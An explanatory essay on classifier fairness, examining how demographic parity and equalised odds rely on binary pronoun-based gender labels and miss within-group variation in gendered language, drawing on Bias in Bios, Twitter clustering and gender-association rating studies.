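# What demographic parity and equalised odds leave out about gender in text

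## Classifying people from text and labelling their gender

Group fairness criteria test statistically whether a classifier, a program that sorts people or things into categories, treats groups of people alike. Each criterion compares a rate between groups, such as the share of women and men who get a positive result. Demographic parity and equalised odds are two widely used criteria. Applying either one requires first assigning every person to a group. When the data are text, this usually means inferring gender from a pronoun or first name and recording it as "she" or "he".

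A gender label captures little of the gender in a text. Two women in the same job can describe themselves differently, one mentioning her children and volunteer work, the other her awards. A classifier that satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds might still favour one of these women over the other because her text is closer to what people expect of women or of men. If so, we also need to know how to measure the effect and when to call it unfair.

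### From a biography to a decision

Much of the research uses a single task, occupation classification, in which a program predicts a person's occupation from a short online biography. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard dataset for this task and illustrates it with an invented nurse, Nancy Lee. The program does not receive the first sentence of her biography, which states that she is a registered nurse. It has to predict "nurse" from the rest, which mentions a degree from Lehigh University and years of work in weight loss surgery and patient support.

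A first step turns the text into numbers, which researchers call features. The simplest method, the bag of words, goes through a long vocabulary and records a 1 for each word that occurs in the biography and a 0 for each word that does not, so that word order disappears. De-Arteaga and colleagues also tried word embeddings (lists of numbers that place words with similar uses near one another) and a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in sequence. For the bag of words and the embeddings they used logistic regression. This method learns a weight $w_j$ for each feature $x_j$ and a constant $b$, and squeezes the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1:

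$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j x_j)}}$$

The result is a score for each occupation, the estimated probability that the person has that occupation. If "patient" has a positive weight for nurses, a biography containing that word gets a higher nurse score. To name a single occupation, the program picks the one with the highest score. To answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone is a surgeon, it compares the surgeon score with a threshold, say 0.5, and returns "yes" if the score is above it. Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold, and lowering it identifies more of the surgeons but also labels more people as surgeons who are not.

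Language models can also classify biographies by occupation, with a few example biographies in the prompt. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini name an occupation for each biography and give a confidence between 0 and 100, which they used as a score.

For the surgeon question, a true positive is a surgeon whom the program labels a surgeon, and a false negative is a surgeon whom it misses. A false positive is somebody else, perhaps a physician, whom it wrongly labels a surgeon; a true negative is a non-surgeon whom it correctly leaves out. Two rates follow from these counts:

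- The true positive rate is the number of true positives divided by the number of actual surgeons. It gives the share of surgeons whom the program finds.
- The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who are not surgeons.

Many professionals have websites that do not list their occupation in a structured form, and De-Arteaga and colleagues, two of whom worked at LinkedIn, describe recruiters browsing these sites by hand to work it out. A program that does this instead can affect who sees a job advertisement and whom a recruiter contacts. A surgeon whom it labels a nurse will not appear in a search for surgeons, and will probably never find out. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) points to two laws that require audits of systems like these, the European Union's AI Act and New York City's Local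 Law 144, which covers software for employment decisions. However, a person's current occupation is about the easiest thing a recruiting system has to establish. Skills and "potential" are harder, so results on this task bear on hiring only indirectly.

### The Bias in Bios dataset

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected their biographies from sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dated from 2014 to 2018. They searched for lines that began with two capitalised words, as a name does, followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the US government's list of occupations. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, merged some titles (an economics professor became a professor) and removed duplicates. That left 397,340 biographies in English, with a median length of 72 words and punctuation marks. Professors account for 118,400 of them, about 30%, and rappers for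 only 1,406. The job title in each biography's first sentence became its correct occupation, so the program has to classify the biography without that sentence.

De-Arteaga and colleagues labelled gender using the pronouns in each biography. They took "she" or "he" as a likely sign of how the person identifies, because people usually write professional biographies in the third person, either about themselves or about somebody they know. They concede that they cannot be sure the subjects wrote the texts. The label therefore records which pronoun a biography uses, which may not match the person's gender identity, meaning their own sense of their gender.

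The scheme leaves out anyone whose biography uses "they" or another pronoun, and De-Arteaga and colleagues state that a binary model of gender erases people who do not fit it. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) later tried to fill this gap by running the same kind of search for biographies with pronouns such as "they", "xe" and "hir". Because "they" often refers to several people, they checked a sample of 2,000 by hand. Professor was the only occupation with more than 20 usable biographies. It had 21, too few to support any statistical conclusion, compared with 10,677 biographies of professors with "she" in the comparison group.

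The copy of *Bias in Bios* on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing datasets, has 396,189 biographies, slightly fewer than the original. It keeps the original study's two-valued gender label, allowing only 0 or 1, so anyone who works from the copy has the same limit. The dataset also leaves out people with no online biography in English, and its demographics differ from those of the workforce. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this unlikely to undermine their findings. That seems right for comparing women and men within the dataset, though it would be a stretch to treat the numbers as facts about surgeons in general.

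### Gaps in the true positive rate

For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues subtracted the men's true positive rate from the women's. With pronouns and first names left in the text, the bag-of-words classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons.

A gap of this kind makes a minority smaller. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, so out of 1,000 surgeons 146 would be women and 854 men. At the rates above, the classifier finds about 80 of the women and 606 of the men, and women make up only 11.6% of the surgeons it finds. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of women in an occupation, and $\mathrm{TPR}_w$ and $\mathrm{TPR}_m$ are the true positive rates for women and men, the share of women among the true positives is

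$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}_w}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}_w + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{TPR}_m}$$

which is below $\pi$ whenever $\mathrm{TPR}_w$ is below $\mathrm{TPR}_m$.

Across all 28 occupations, including surgeons, the gap rose and fell with the share of women, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three ways of representing the text. The classifiers tended to do worse on whichever gender was scarce in an occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe this as compounding an existing imbalance. In their simulation, the people found in one round became the whole candidate pool for the next, and the minority shrank each round. People can enter real labour markets in other ways, so the simulation is best read as showing the direction of the effect.

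To find out how much of this comes from the pronouns themselves, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies, swapped "she" and "he", and changed nothing else. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the bag of words, 12.2% with word embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network. Of the female rappers whom the bag-of-words classifier got right only after the swap, it had originally labelled 14.7% as models. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the swap does not show what the classifier would predict for a person of the other gender, because much else in a biography varies with gender too.

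These are results from 2019, on models that are now very old. More recent models still show differences, though their size depends a good deal on the measure:

- *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested Llama-3.1, an open language model from Meta, on a reduced version of the dataset. The overall gap in true positive rates was 6.05 percentage points, but the root-mean-square of the gaps in individual occupations was 28.5. Gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in an overall figure. Small numbers of biographies in the rarer occupations may also have inflated the second one.
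- For GPT-4.1-mini, Hartmann and colleagues measured how well the scores rank people in an occupation above people outside it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Women and men differed by only about 0.02 to 0.045.
- Among biographies of health workers, Biswas and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 predicted "nurse" for 30.0% of women and 2.8% of men, and "physician" for 42.3% of women and 57.1% of men.

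The last comparison looks the most dramatic but is the hardest to interpret. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 91% of the nurses in the dataset are women. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would therefore predict "nurse" far more often for women. True positive rates avoid this problem because they compare women who are nurses with men who are nurses.

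The worry about compounding now also applies to language models, which increasingly train on text that other models wrote. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies it had generated. When each synthetic biography continued the opening of a real one, an index of the gaps in true positive rates rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. When the model instead wrote new biographies after three examples, the index rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, while accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%. Feedback can therefore widen the gaps, but it did not do so steadily in every set-up, and results from a model with half a billion parameters are weak evidence about much larger ones.

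### What remains after deleting pronouns and names

An obvious remedy is to delete explicit signs of gender from the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, gendered pronouns and the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms". Accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps shrank, so the deletion is worth doing. But large gaps remained in some occupations, and their correlation with the share of women only fell to between 0.71 and 0.74. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the deletion to the curtain at a blind orchestra audition, where the jury can still hear the candidate's shoes.

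To see how much information about gender was left, they trained a second classifier to guess "she" or "he" from the stripped biographies. They used 21 occupations with equal numbers of women and men in each, so that the classifier could not infer gender from occupation alone. It was right 65.5% of the time with the bag of words and 68.2% with the neural network, compared with 50% by chance. The stripped biographies therefore still contained some information about gender, but the signal was modest, and the classifier was wrong for about one person in three.

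The words behind it include "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", which were consistently the most informative for the neural network. The network that predicted occupations gave more weight to "women" once the pronouns were removed. Cheng and colleagues found "miss", "mom", "wife", "mother" and "husband" among the gendered words that influenced their occupation classifiers. An and colleagues print a dietitian's biography that still mentions "becoming a new mom" after the name and pronouns were removed.

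Deleting these words too would achieve little. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word in the vocabulary against its correlation with gender and concluded that removing all the correlated words was not feasible. Many of them also carry information about the job, as "women" does in the biography of a historian of women's suffrage.

A harder difficulty is that nobody knows exactly what the leftover differences are. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that women and men may present themselves differently, or may specialise in different things within an occupation. An employer could have a good reason to care about a specialism but would find it much harder to justify caring about writing style, and the classifier processes both as weighted words. Cheng and colleagues focus on the link with gendered ways of writing. They use the term "social norm bias" for cases where a classifier's scores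 are associated with conformity to gender norms among people with the same gender label.

### Lost opportunities and distorted portrayals

Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm that such a classifier can do. Allocational harm occurs when a system gives some people fewer opportunities or resources, as when a recruiter's software overlooks a qualified surgeon. Representational harm lies in how a system portrays people, whether or not anyone loses a job as a result. Cheng and colleagues give the example of Twitter users who complained that Google's search results labelled famous women scientists as teachers while labelling their male peers correctly. A scientist mislabelled in this way may lose no income, but people who look her up get a false picture of her, and women become less visible in her field.

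One wrong label can do both kinds of damage, even when there is no gap between women and men as groups. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies the same share of female surgeons as of male surgeons, but the women it misses are mostly those who write about their families. The recruiter doesn't call those women, and the search results make it look as if female surgeons seldom mention having children.

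## What gender can mean in a text

People use the word "gender" for the label in a dataset, for how feminine or masculine a text seems to its readers, and for other things. Anyone who tests whether a classifier is fair to different genders has picked one of these meanings, often without noticing.

### Identity, expression, norms and labels

Gender identity, a person's own sense of their gender, is separate from gender expression, which is how they present it to others, for instance through their clothes, voice or writing style. Gender norms are shared expectations about how women and men behave and speak, and about how other people describe them. A person's gender expression may not follow the norms for their gender identity. For example, a surgeon may be sure that she is a woman and still write about herself in the blunt, self-promoting style that her colleagues expect from men.

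Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, study programs that work out which words in a text refer to the same person. They count identity, expression, norms and how others perceive a person as aspects of gender. People can form these perceptions from very little information. In one example, a patient hears that a nurse is coming and forms expectations about the nurse's face, hair and clothes before anyone enters the room.

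A gender label is whatever a dataset records under "gender", which could be any of these things. Which one it is depends on how the researchers obtained the label, and Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, complains that many studies never explain this. Larson recommends asking people, since in most circumstances they can say what their gender is. Researchers still have to process the answers. In an earlier study, Larson gave participants an empty text box and got eight labels, among them "Fem", "Cis Male" and "Masculine", then grouped them as "Gender F" and "Gender M". Larson concedes that this produced two categories again, though readers could at least see how the labels had been grouped.

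The gender labels in the Bias in Bios dataset come from pronouns, and nobody asked the people described how they identify. There is also a philosophical reason to doubt that a pronoun records a fact. In *Telling Gender*, Kukla and Lance (2023) argue that when people ascribe a gender, by choosing a pronoun or by announcing "I am a man", they are not primarily making a truth claim. At the opposite extreme from self-identification, *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) defines gender as the category that a language model attributes to an imaginary writer, so there is no person whose identity the label could get wrong.

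These choices rest on different ideas of what gender is, and Larson describes three. On the folk view, gender is the same as biological sex, and there are obviously two kinds of people. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) adds that on this view a person's gender cannot change. On the performative view, which owes most to the philosopher Judith Butler, people produce gender through repeated acts, including speaking and writing, that follow norms and so reinforce them.

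The third approach comes from social psychology. Researchers list traits that cluster around "masculine" and "feminine" and measure how closely a person fits each cluster. The Bem Sex Role Inventory, a questionnaire from 1974, counts self-reliance and athleticism as masculine, and sympathy and loyalty as feminine. Gender measured this way is a matter of degree rather than a category.

Critics of group fairness criteria mostly need something like the psychologists' approach, because they want to know how closely a text fits what people expect of women or of men. But such measures become outdated as those expectations change. Larson cites a meta-analysis by Twenge (1997) in which women's masculinity scores on the inventory had risen steadily over 15 years. Gender roles had changed, but the inventory still reflected the stereotypes of 1974. The same will happen to norm scorers, which are models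 that estimate how closely a text resembles texts with a given gender label. One trained on biographies collected between 2014 and 2018 measures conformity to the norms of those years.

### Gender in grammar and vocabulary

Languages have kinds of gender of their own. Cao and Daumé distinguish three:

- Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes with which other words must agree, as in French. Most linguists hold that English has none.
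- Referential gender marks an actual person as female, male or neither. "She" does this when it refers to a particular surgeon, and so does "policeman" when it refers to a particular man.
- Lexical gender belongs to a word itself, whether or not it picks anyone out. The sentence "Every son loves his parents" is about no son in particular, yet "son" is a masculine word and takes "his".

A text can suggest gender without using any gendered words. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will assume that the cousin is a woman because of their expectations about librarians. Such expectations reflect what Cao and Daumé call "social gender", the roles and traits that society imposes on women and men.

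These distinctions help explain why deleting pronouns and names from the biographies left so much information about gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed most of the referential gender but left in words that carry lexical gender, such as "mother" and "husband". Cao and Daumé compiled a long list of such words for English, so a determined researcher could remove or replace most of them. They write that social cues are impossible to remove because they can occur anywhere.

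The kinds of gender also do not always match one another or a person's identity. Some men who perform in drag are "she" on stage and "he" at home. Cao and Daumé point out that a program that extracts work histories from résumés might miss the earlier jobs of a man who has transitioned, because older documents refer to him with a different pronoun. Comparing everyone labelled "he" with everyone labelled "she" would be unlikely to reveal this problem, since a few such errors hardly change either group's average.

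### The person described, the writer and the reader

A text can involve several people, so we need to specify whose gender we mean as well as which kind. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) separate the gender of the person a text is about, the person it is addressed to, and the person speaking or writing. One example is the message "John, it's Jane. Alex says they'll be late." Going by the usual associations of the names, the addressee is masculine and the writer feminine. If Alex is non-binary, Dinan and colleagues would label Alex, the person described, as neutral. (They keep a separate label, "unknown", for people whose gender readers cannot work out from the text.) A single gender label for the message would be wrong about two of the three people. A bag of words would add to the problem by recording "John", "Jane" and "they" but not who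 was writing.

Dinan and colleagues used eight collections of English text to train one classifier to recognise gender along each dimension and a joint classifier for all three. Wikipedia biographies supplied labels for the person described, and restaurant reviews supplied labels for the writer. Film dialogue and online chat supplied some labels for both speaker and addressee. Hardly any of the texts had all three labels. Where the gender of the person described was missing, the researchers filled it in with another classifier. Where the speaker's or addressee's was missing, they assigned one at random and changed it between rounds of training. Each classifier converts the text and the possible labels into lists of numbers and picks the label whose numbers best match the text's.

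For the test, crowdworkers held conversations and then rewrote each line so that it was clearly about, addressed to or spoken by a woman or a man. "I went for a coffee with my friend and her dog" would count as a line about a woman because of the word "her". The table gives the average of each classifier's accuracy on masculine lines and its accuracy on feminine lines, in per cent. Random guessing would score 50.

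| Training | Person described | Addressee | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person described only | 70.4 | 44.4 | 67.8 |
| Addressee only | 50.1 | 49.4 | 50.4 |
| Speaker only | 47.0 | 57.3 | 78.2 |
| All three jointly | 62.6 | 78.3 | 72.2 |

A classifier trained to identify the gender of speakers was right about 78.2% of speakers but no better than chance about the people described, so the clues to the two evidently differ. But the classifier trained on people described was right about 67.8% of speakers, so Dinan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that classifiers trained on one dimension cannot transfer to the others. The results for the classifier trained on addressees are no evidence either way, because that classifier had failed to learn. It labelled nearly everything masculine, even though the joint classifier did well on the same lines.

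The workers had set out to make gender obvious, so these figures overstate how well the classifiers do on ordinary text. On ordinary chat and film dialogue, the joint classifier identified the gender of speakers and addressees with only 54% to 60% accuracy. It was more accurate for reviewers' gender, at about 70%.

I find the separation of dimensions most convincing in what Dinan and colleagues report about offensive comments.

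The joint classifier labelled a collection of messages that people had already sorted into offensive and safe. Among the messages it labelled masculine or feminine by speaker, 65% of the offensive ones were labelled masculine, compared with 42% of the safe ones. The direction reversed for the person described, with 71% of the offensive messages labelled masculine and 81% of the safe ones. Whether offensive text is "more masculine" therefore depends on whose gender is measured. The classifier's errors affect these percentages, but they would have to be large and lopsided to produce the reversal.

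Counting obviously gendered words would miss much of this, because those words mostly reflect the topic. Dinan and colleagues also trained a text generator that takes an instruction about gender. It wrote "Awwww, that sounds wonderful" when the speaker was set to feminine and "You can do it bro!" when set to masculine. Of the gendered words (such as "her" or "brother") in the text from feminine speakers, 51% were masculine, compared with 20% in text about women.

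In a professional biography, the gender label describes the subject. If the subject is a woman who wrote the text herself, the label also describes the writer, and the style is part of her gender expression. If a hospital's press office wrote it, the style reflects what the press office thought worth mentioning about a woman. A classifier that penalises that style lowers her surgeon score in both cases, but in the second she may never have seen the words that lowered it.

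### Four complaints about binary labels

Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 304 papers available before June 2021 and found that most treat gender as binary. Critics tend to raise several objections to this practice together, but a researcher can address one without addressing the others.

One complaint is that there are too few categories, so people who are neither women nor men are left out of the data or given the wrong label. Adding labels, as Facebook did in 2015 when it let users type in their own, helps only if the data includes enough people under each one. Cheng and colleagues found too few biographies with pronouns other than "he" or "she" to draw any conclusion. A catch-all category can also give non-binary people little recognition. Dinan and colleagues' "neutral" category, for example, includes both non-binary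 people and a magic tree, which is an example they give themselves.

Another complaint is that labels are categories where degrees would fit better. Adding labels beyond two does not distinguish a surgeon who writes about her children from one who writes about her awards, because both are "she". Distinguishing them requires some kind of score.

One objection to scoring gender on a single scale from masculine to feminine is that gender has more than one axis. A biography with no gendered content scores in the middle, and so does one that mentions both a rugby career and a knitting circle, because the two cancel out. The Bem inventory avoids this by scoring masculinity and femininity separately, so a person can score high or low on both.

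The middle of the scale may not be neutral, either. In *Crossing the Gender Binary*, Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026) hid one word at a time in sentences from twentieth-century novels and had a language model suggest replacements. Where the hidden word was "person" or "people", 14.9% of the suggestions were masculine and 7.5% feminine. Where it was "woman", 16.8% were masculine, about twice the share of feminine suggestions for "man". If men are the default human beings in ordinary English, a text that a model scores as gender-neutral may already lean masculine.

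The last complaint is that a gender label belongs to a person and stays the same across everything they write, while a classifier of biographies processes only a text. The same surgeon might write a warm profile for patients and a dry one for a conference, and get different scores for the two. Liu and colleagues state that their own scale "plots words, not persons". A feminine text also doesn't prove that its writer or its subject is a woman.

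Scoring texts along several scales would answer three of these complaints fairly well. It would do little about the missing categories, because the scales need examples of feminine and masculine writing, and those usually come from texts labelled "she" or "he". The crude label also has some merit. A recruiter who rejects every woman is discriminating by category, and comparing women with men is the right way to catch it. Larson advises researchers to avoid gender as a variable unless they need it, but accepts that they do need it when checking a system for bias.

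### Variation among women and among men

How much a binary gender label misses is partly an empirical question. The label would miss little if women mostly wrote like each other and men mostly wrote like each other, but the two groups wrote differently.

Older studies of large text collections found that women preferred "involved" language, with more words such as "I" and "you", while men preferred "informational" language, with more prepositions and longer words. Herring and Paolillo (2006) found the same difference in blogs, then accounted for each blog's genre. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2014) recount in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media* that women more often kept diaries and men more often wrote "filter" blogs, which commented on links. The significant differences between women and men disappeared within each genre.

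Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Say that diaries contain 12 involved words per hundred and filter blogs 6, whoever writes them, and that 70% of the women and 40% of the men keep diaries. The averages are then

$$0.7 \times 12 + 0.3 \times 6 = 10.2 \quad \text{for women}, \qquad 0.4 \times 12 + 0.6 \times 6 = 8.4 \quad \text{for men}$$

even though a woman and a man who keep the same kind of blog write identically. The gap of 1.8 comes entirely from the choice of genre.

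Gender may still be part of why more women kept diaries, but the finding undermines the idea of a general female style that women carry from one kind of text to another. The gender labels are a weakness in this evidence. Larson points out that Herring and Paolillo assigned them by reading the blogs for clues, including gendered language, and did not publish their coding rules. Using language to decide who is a woman ought to exaggerate the differences in language between women and men, so it is unlikely to explain why those differences disappeared. But mistakes in the labels would blur real differences, and so might a small sample within each genre.

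The same thing could happen in biographies. A profile for patients and a list of publications are different genres. If women write patient profiles more often than men do, a classifier that favours publication lists will seem to favour masculine writing.

Bamman and colleagues looked for this kind of variation on Twitter. They collected public messages from users in the United States between January and June 2011 and kept only users in regular conversation with others, defined as having exchanged mentions with between 4 and 100 contacts. That left 14,464 users and 9,212,118 tweets. They assigned each user the gender that was more common for their first name in historical US government records. Few names were ambiguous, and for half the users, the name belonged to the majority gender at least 99.6% of the time.

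Like earlier researchers, they first trained a logistic regression to predict each user's gender from the 10,000 most common words and symbols. It was right for 88.0% of users it had not seen, compared with 56% for always guessing "man". This is much more accurate than De-Arteaga and colleagues' result on short, stripped biographies, but each Twitter user contributed more than 600 tweets on average, with nothing deleted.

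The aggregate differences were mostly familiar. Women used more emoticons, more abbreviations such as "omg" and more words for relatives. Men used more swear words and more numbers, and mentioned about 30% more named entities, such as sports teams, companies and politicians.

A classifier can reach 88% accuracy on binary labels by adding up thousands of slight tendencies, even if there is a great deal of variety among women and among men. To examine that variety, Bamman and colleagues set gender aside and grouped people by the words they used. They first balanced the numbers of women and men. Their algorithm assigned everyone at random to one of 20 clusters, worked out the average word use of each cluster, moved each person to the nearest one, and repeated the last two steps until the clusters settled. They then dropped three clusters with fewer than 100 people.

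Although the algorithm had no information about gender, 14 of the remaining 17 clusters were at least 60% female or at least 60% male. So gender does structure how people write. It does so in several ways, however, and some of them contradict the averages:

- Overall, women used fewer dictionary words than men, 74.2 per hundred against 74.9. In the most female cluster, which was 90% women and whose typical words included "hubs" (for husband), "recipe" and "fabric", the rate was 75.6.
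- Overall, men used more taboo words than women, 0.69 per hundred against 0.47. Four mostly male clusters, with typical words from software, sport, marketing and politics, used fewer than the average woman.
- In the clusters devoted to sport, politics and technology, women were a minority but mentioned named entities about as often as the men around them, and well above the average for men overall.

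The pattern among women in the sport and politics clusters matches what Herring and Paolillo found in blogs. People who write about ice hockey name teams and players, and men on Twitter wrote about such topics more often.

The clusters dominated by women included 1,242 men, and those dominated by men included 1,052 women, together roughly 18% of the people in the 17 clusters. Bamman and colleagues argue against treating these people as noise, because the way they write fits the people they associate with.

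The classifier's confidence in a user's gender correlated with the share of same-gender people among that user's contacts, at 0.38 for women and 0.33 for men. On average, 58% of a woman's contacts were women. The figure was 77% for the tenth of women whose language the classifier rated most typically female, and 40% for the least typical tenth. Men showed the same pattern, with 78% male contacts for those whose language was most typically male and 49% for those whose language was least so.

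Correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained, and they do not establish the cause. Bamman and colleagues lean towards the explanation that people adapt their writing to their readers. In that case, some of what the classifier attributes to the writer's gender is due to the addressee's. Alternatively, a woman who follows American football may both write about it and meet many men through it. Under either explanation, her language reflects her circumstances rather than a failed attempt to write like a woman.

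The study criticises binary labels but relies on them itself. A "female" cluster is one in which most people have women's names. The clusters include non-binary users, but nobody can identify them because the method gave them a binary label based on their first names. The method also excludes anyone with a first name too rare for the records, which probably removes some ethnic groups more than others. Several clusters seem to reflect age or race as much as gender, as Bamman and colleagues acknowledge, and a different number of clusters would have divided people differently. Larson considers the study more cautious than others in the field but thinks its use of names is open to the usual criticism. These limitations don't support the idea of a uniform female style, but they do mean that the 18% depends on one way of dividing up Twitter users in 2011, and there is no reason to expect the same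 share among surgeons' biographies.

### Are masculine and feminine opposites?

Bamman and colleagues studied how people write, while a recent dataset of human ratings, GAPA (Gender Associations of Physical Attributes), covers how people read. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) built it for *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, to test the common advice that software describing a picture should mention "short hair" or "a defined jawline" rather than guess "he" or "she". This advice assumes that such physical descriptions are gender-neutral.

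They gathered 316 physical descriptions: 170 from language models, 96 from six popular novels and 50 from people who had looked at pictures of faces. They then collected 14,706 ratings from 304 participants in the United States, who judged on a scale from 1 to 7 how likely it was that someone would say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had a given attribute. A participant who rated "broad shoulders" for women did not also rate it for men, so nobody compared the two directly.

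Participants gave one gender significantly higher ratings than the others for 53% of the descriptions. That is about 167 of 316 tests, whereas chance alone would produce about 16 such results at the usual 5% level. Physical descriptions can evidently carry gender without containing gendered words. The exact percentage is less informative, because it depends on which descriptions were included.

For the complaint about a single axis, the more interesting result is the relation between the ratings for women and the ratings for men. Suppose that each description had one position $g$ on a scale from masculine to feminine, and that this position fixed both ratings:

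$$W = a + g, \qquad M = b - g$$

Here $W$ is the rating for women, $M$ the rating for men, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Whatever raised one rating would lower the other by the same amount, so the correlation between them would be $-1$. Wan and colleagues found a correlation of only $-0.16$.

Disagreement between participants adds noise, which pulls any correlation towards zero, so even a single axis would not have produced a perfect $-1$. But noise is probably not the whole explanation. On a large part of the collection, ratings from one of the language models that Wan and colleagues tested correlated 0.76 with the human ratings for women and 0.63 with those for men. These correlations would not be so high if the human ratings were mostly noise. By the standard correction for unreliable measurements, they imply that a single axis should have produced a correlation of about $-0.48$ ($0.76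 \times 0.63$) or stronger.

The correlation also varied with the source of the descriptions. It was $-0.61$ for descriptions that people had written after looking at faces and $+0.27$ for those from novels, where descriptions with higher ratings for women tended to have higher ratings for men as well. Noise can weaken a negative correlation, but it does not systematically make one positive.

So one position on one scale cannot account for both ratings. Whether this shows that gender itself has several axes is less clear, because there is a duller candidate for the second one. Some descriptions are simply more common than others. People often say that somebody has brown hair and seldom say that somebody has a frail, spotted hand, whatever the person's gender. Let $c$ stand for how common a description is, and suppose that it raises both ratings:

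$$W = c + g, \qquad M = c - g$$

If $c$ and $g$ are unrelated, with variances $V_c$ and $V_g$, the correlation between the ratings is

$$r = \frac{V_c - V_g}{V_c + V_g}$$

It is negative when descriptions differ more in gender than in commonness, and positive when the reverse holds. Leaving noise aside, $-0.61$ requires $V_g$ to be about four times $V_c$, and $+0.27$ requires $V_g$ to be a little over half of $V_c$. Both are plausible given where the descriptions came from. The people looking at faces had to list the features that made them associate a face with a particular gender, so their descriptions were bound to indicate gender. Novelists have no such aim, and they like unusual phrases.

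Wan and colleagues write that the associations follow "a binary axis", but also that the descriptions do not lie along a single opposition. Both can be true if the ratings reflect one main contrast between masculine and feminine along with other factors. Either way, a low rating for men does not imply a high rating for women, so anyone measuring gendered language who collects only one of these ratings has to assume the other.

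Wan and colleagues also trained a model on the ratings to predict ratings for new descriptions, and applied it to characters in 100 works of fiction from before 1923. Male authors described men in terms with slightly weaker feminine associations than female authors did, 4.06 against 4.22 on the seven-point scale. The researchers found no such difference in descriptions of women. The effect is small, and it relies on what Americans today associate with phrases at least a century old. If it holds up, how feminine a male character seems depends partly on the author's gender.

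The ratings measure what people expect others to say, which may differ from what they believe themselves. Participants saw each description on its own, without context that might change its meaning. All the descriptions concern bodies and faces, whereas a professional biography is mostly about work. The study uses three gender categories where Bamman and colleagues used two, and Wan and colleagues describe the three as reference points that do not cover every identity. Participants agreed least about non-binary people. That could mean that people have a shared picture of a woman but not of a non-binary person, in which case there is not much of a norm for the third set of ratings to measure.

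## Demographic parity, equalised odds and what they cannot detect

Gendered language varies in degree and along more than one dimension, but neither fairness criterion measures this variation. Demographic parity uses only each person's gender label and the classifier's decision. Equalised odds also uses the person's true label, such as whether she is a surgeon.

### The definitions

Let $A$ be the gender label, $\hat{Y}$ the decision (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and $Y$ the true outcome (1 for a surgeon, 0 for anyone else). Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group:

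$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{she}) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{he})$$

The left-hand side is the probability of a "yes" given the label "she". In practice this means the share of all women in the data whom the classifier labels surgeons. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this property statistical parity. Their definition covers any set of outcomes $o$ and allows a small difference $\varepsilon$ between the groups:

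$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{o} \bigl|P(o \mid \text{she}) - P(o \mid \text{he})\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

For a yes-or-no decision, the left-hand side is the difference between the two rates. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists a related but looser measure, the "80% rule", which requires the disadvantaged group's rate to be at least 80% of the other group's.

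Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalised odds. Among people with the same true outcome, the decision must be statistically independent of the label:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{she},\, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{he},\, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 1 \text{ and } y = 0$$

With $y=1$ the equation compares true positive rates, and with $y=0$ it compares false positive rates. A weaker criterion, equal opportunity, keeps only the equation for $y=1$. It requires the classifier to correctly identify the same share of female surgeons as of male surgeons, but does not restrict how the classifier labels people who are not surgeons. The gaps that De-Arteaga and colleagues measured in *Bias in Bios* are departures from equal opportunity.

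### What each criterion is for

An auditor can check demographic parity without knowing who is really a surgeon. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks rely on it. The paper shows that demographic parity holds exactly when each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population. Dutch investigators applied a test of this kind to checks on students' entitlement to government grants.

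*Philosophy*, an online chapter about fairness metrics, interprets demographic parity as treating the groups as equally deserving on average, whatever the true outcomes are. That can make sense when the recorded differences between groups are suspect. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) discusses the natural idea that parity is called for when those differences come from unjust social disparities or measurement errors. For example, women may have fewer publications because hospitals gave them less time for research.

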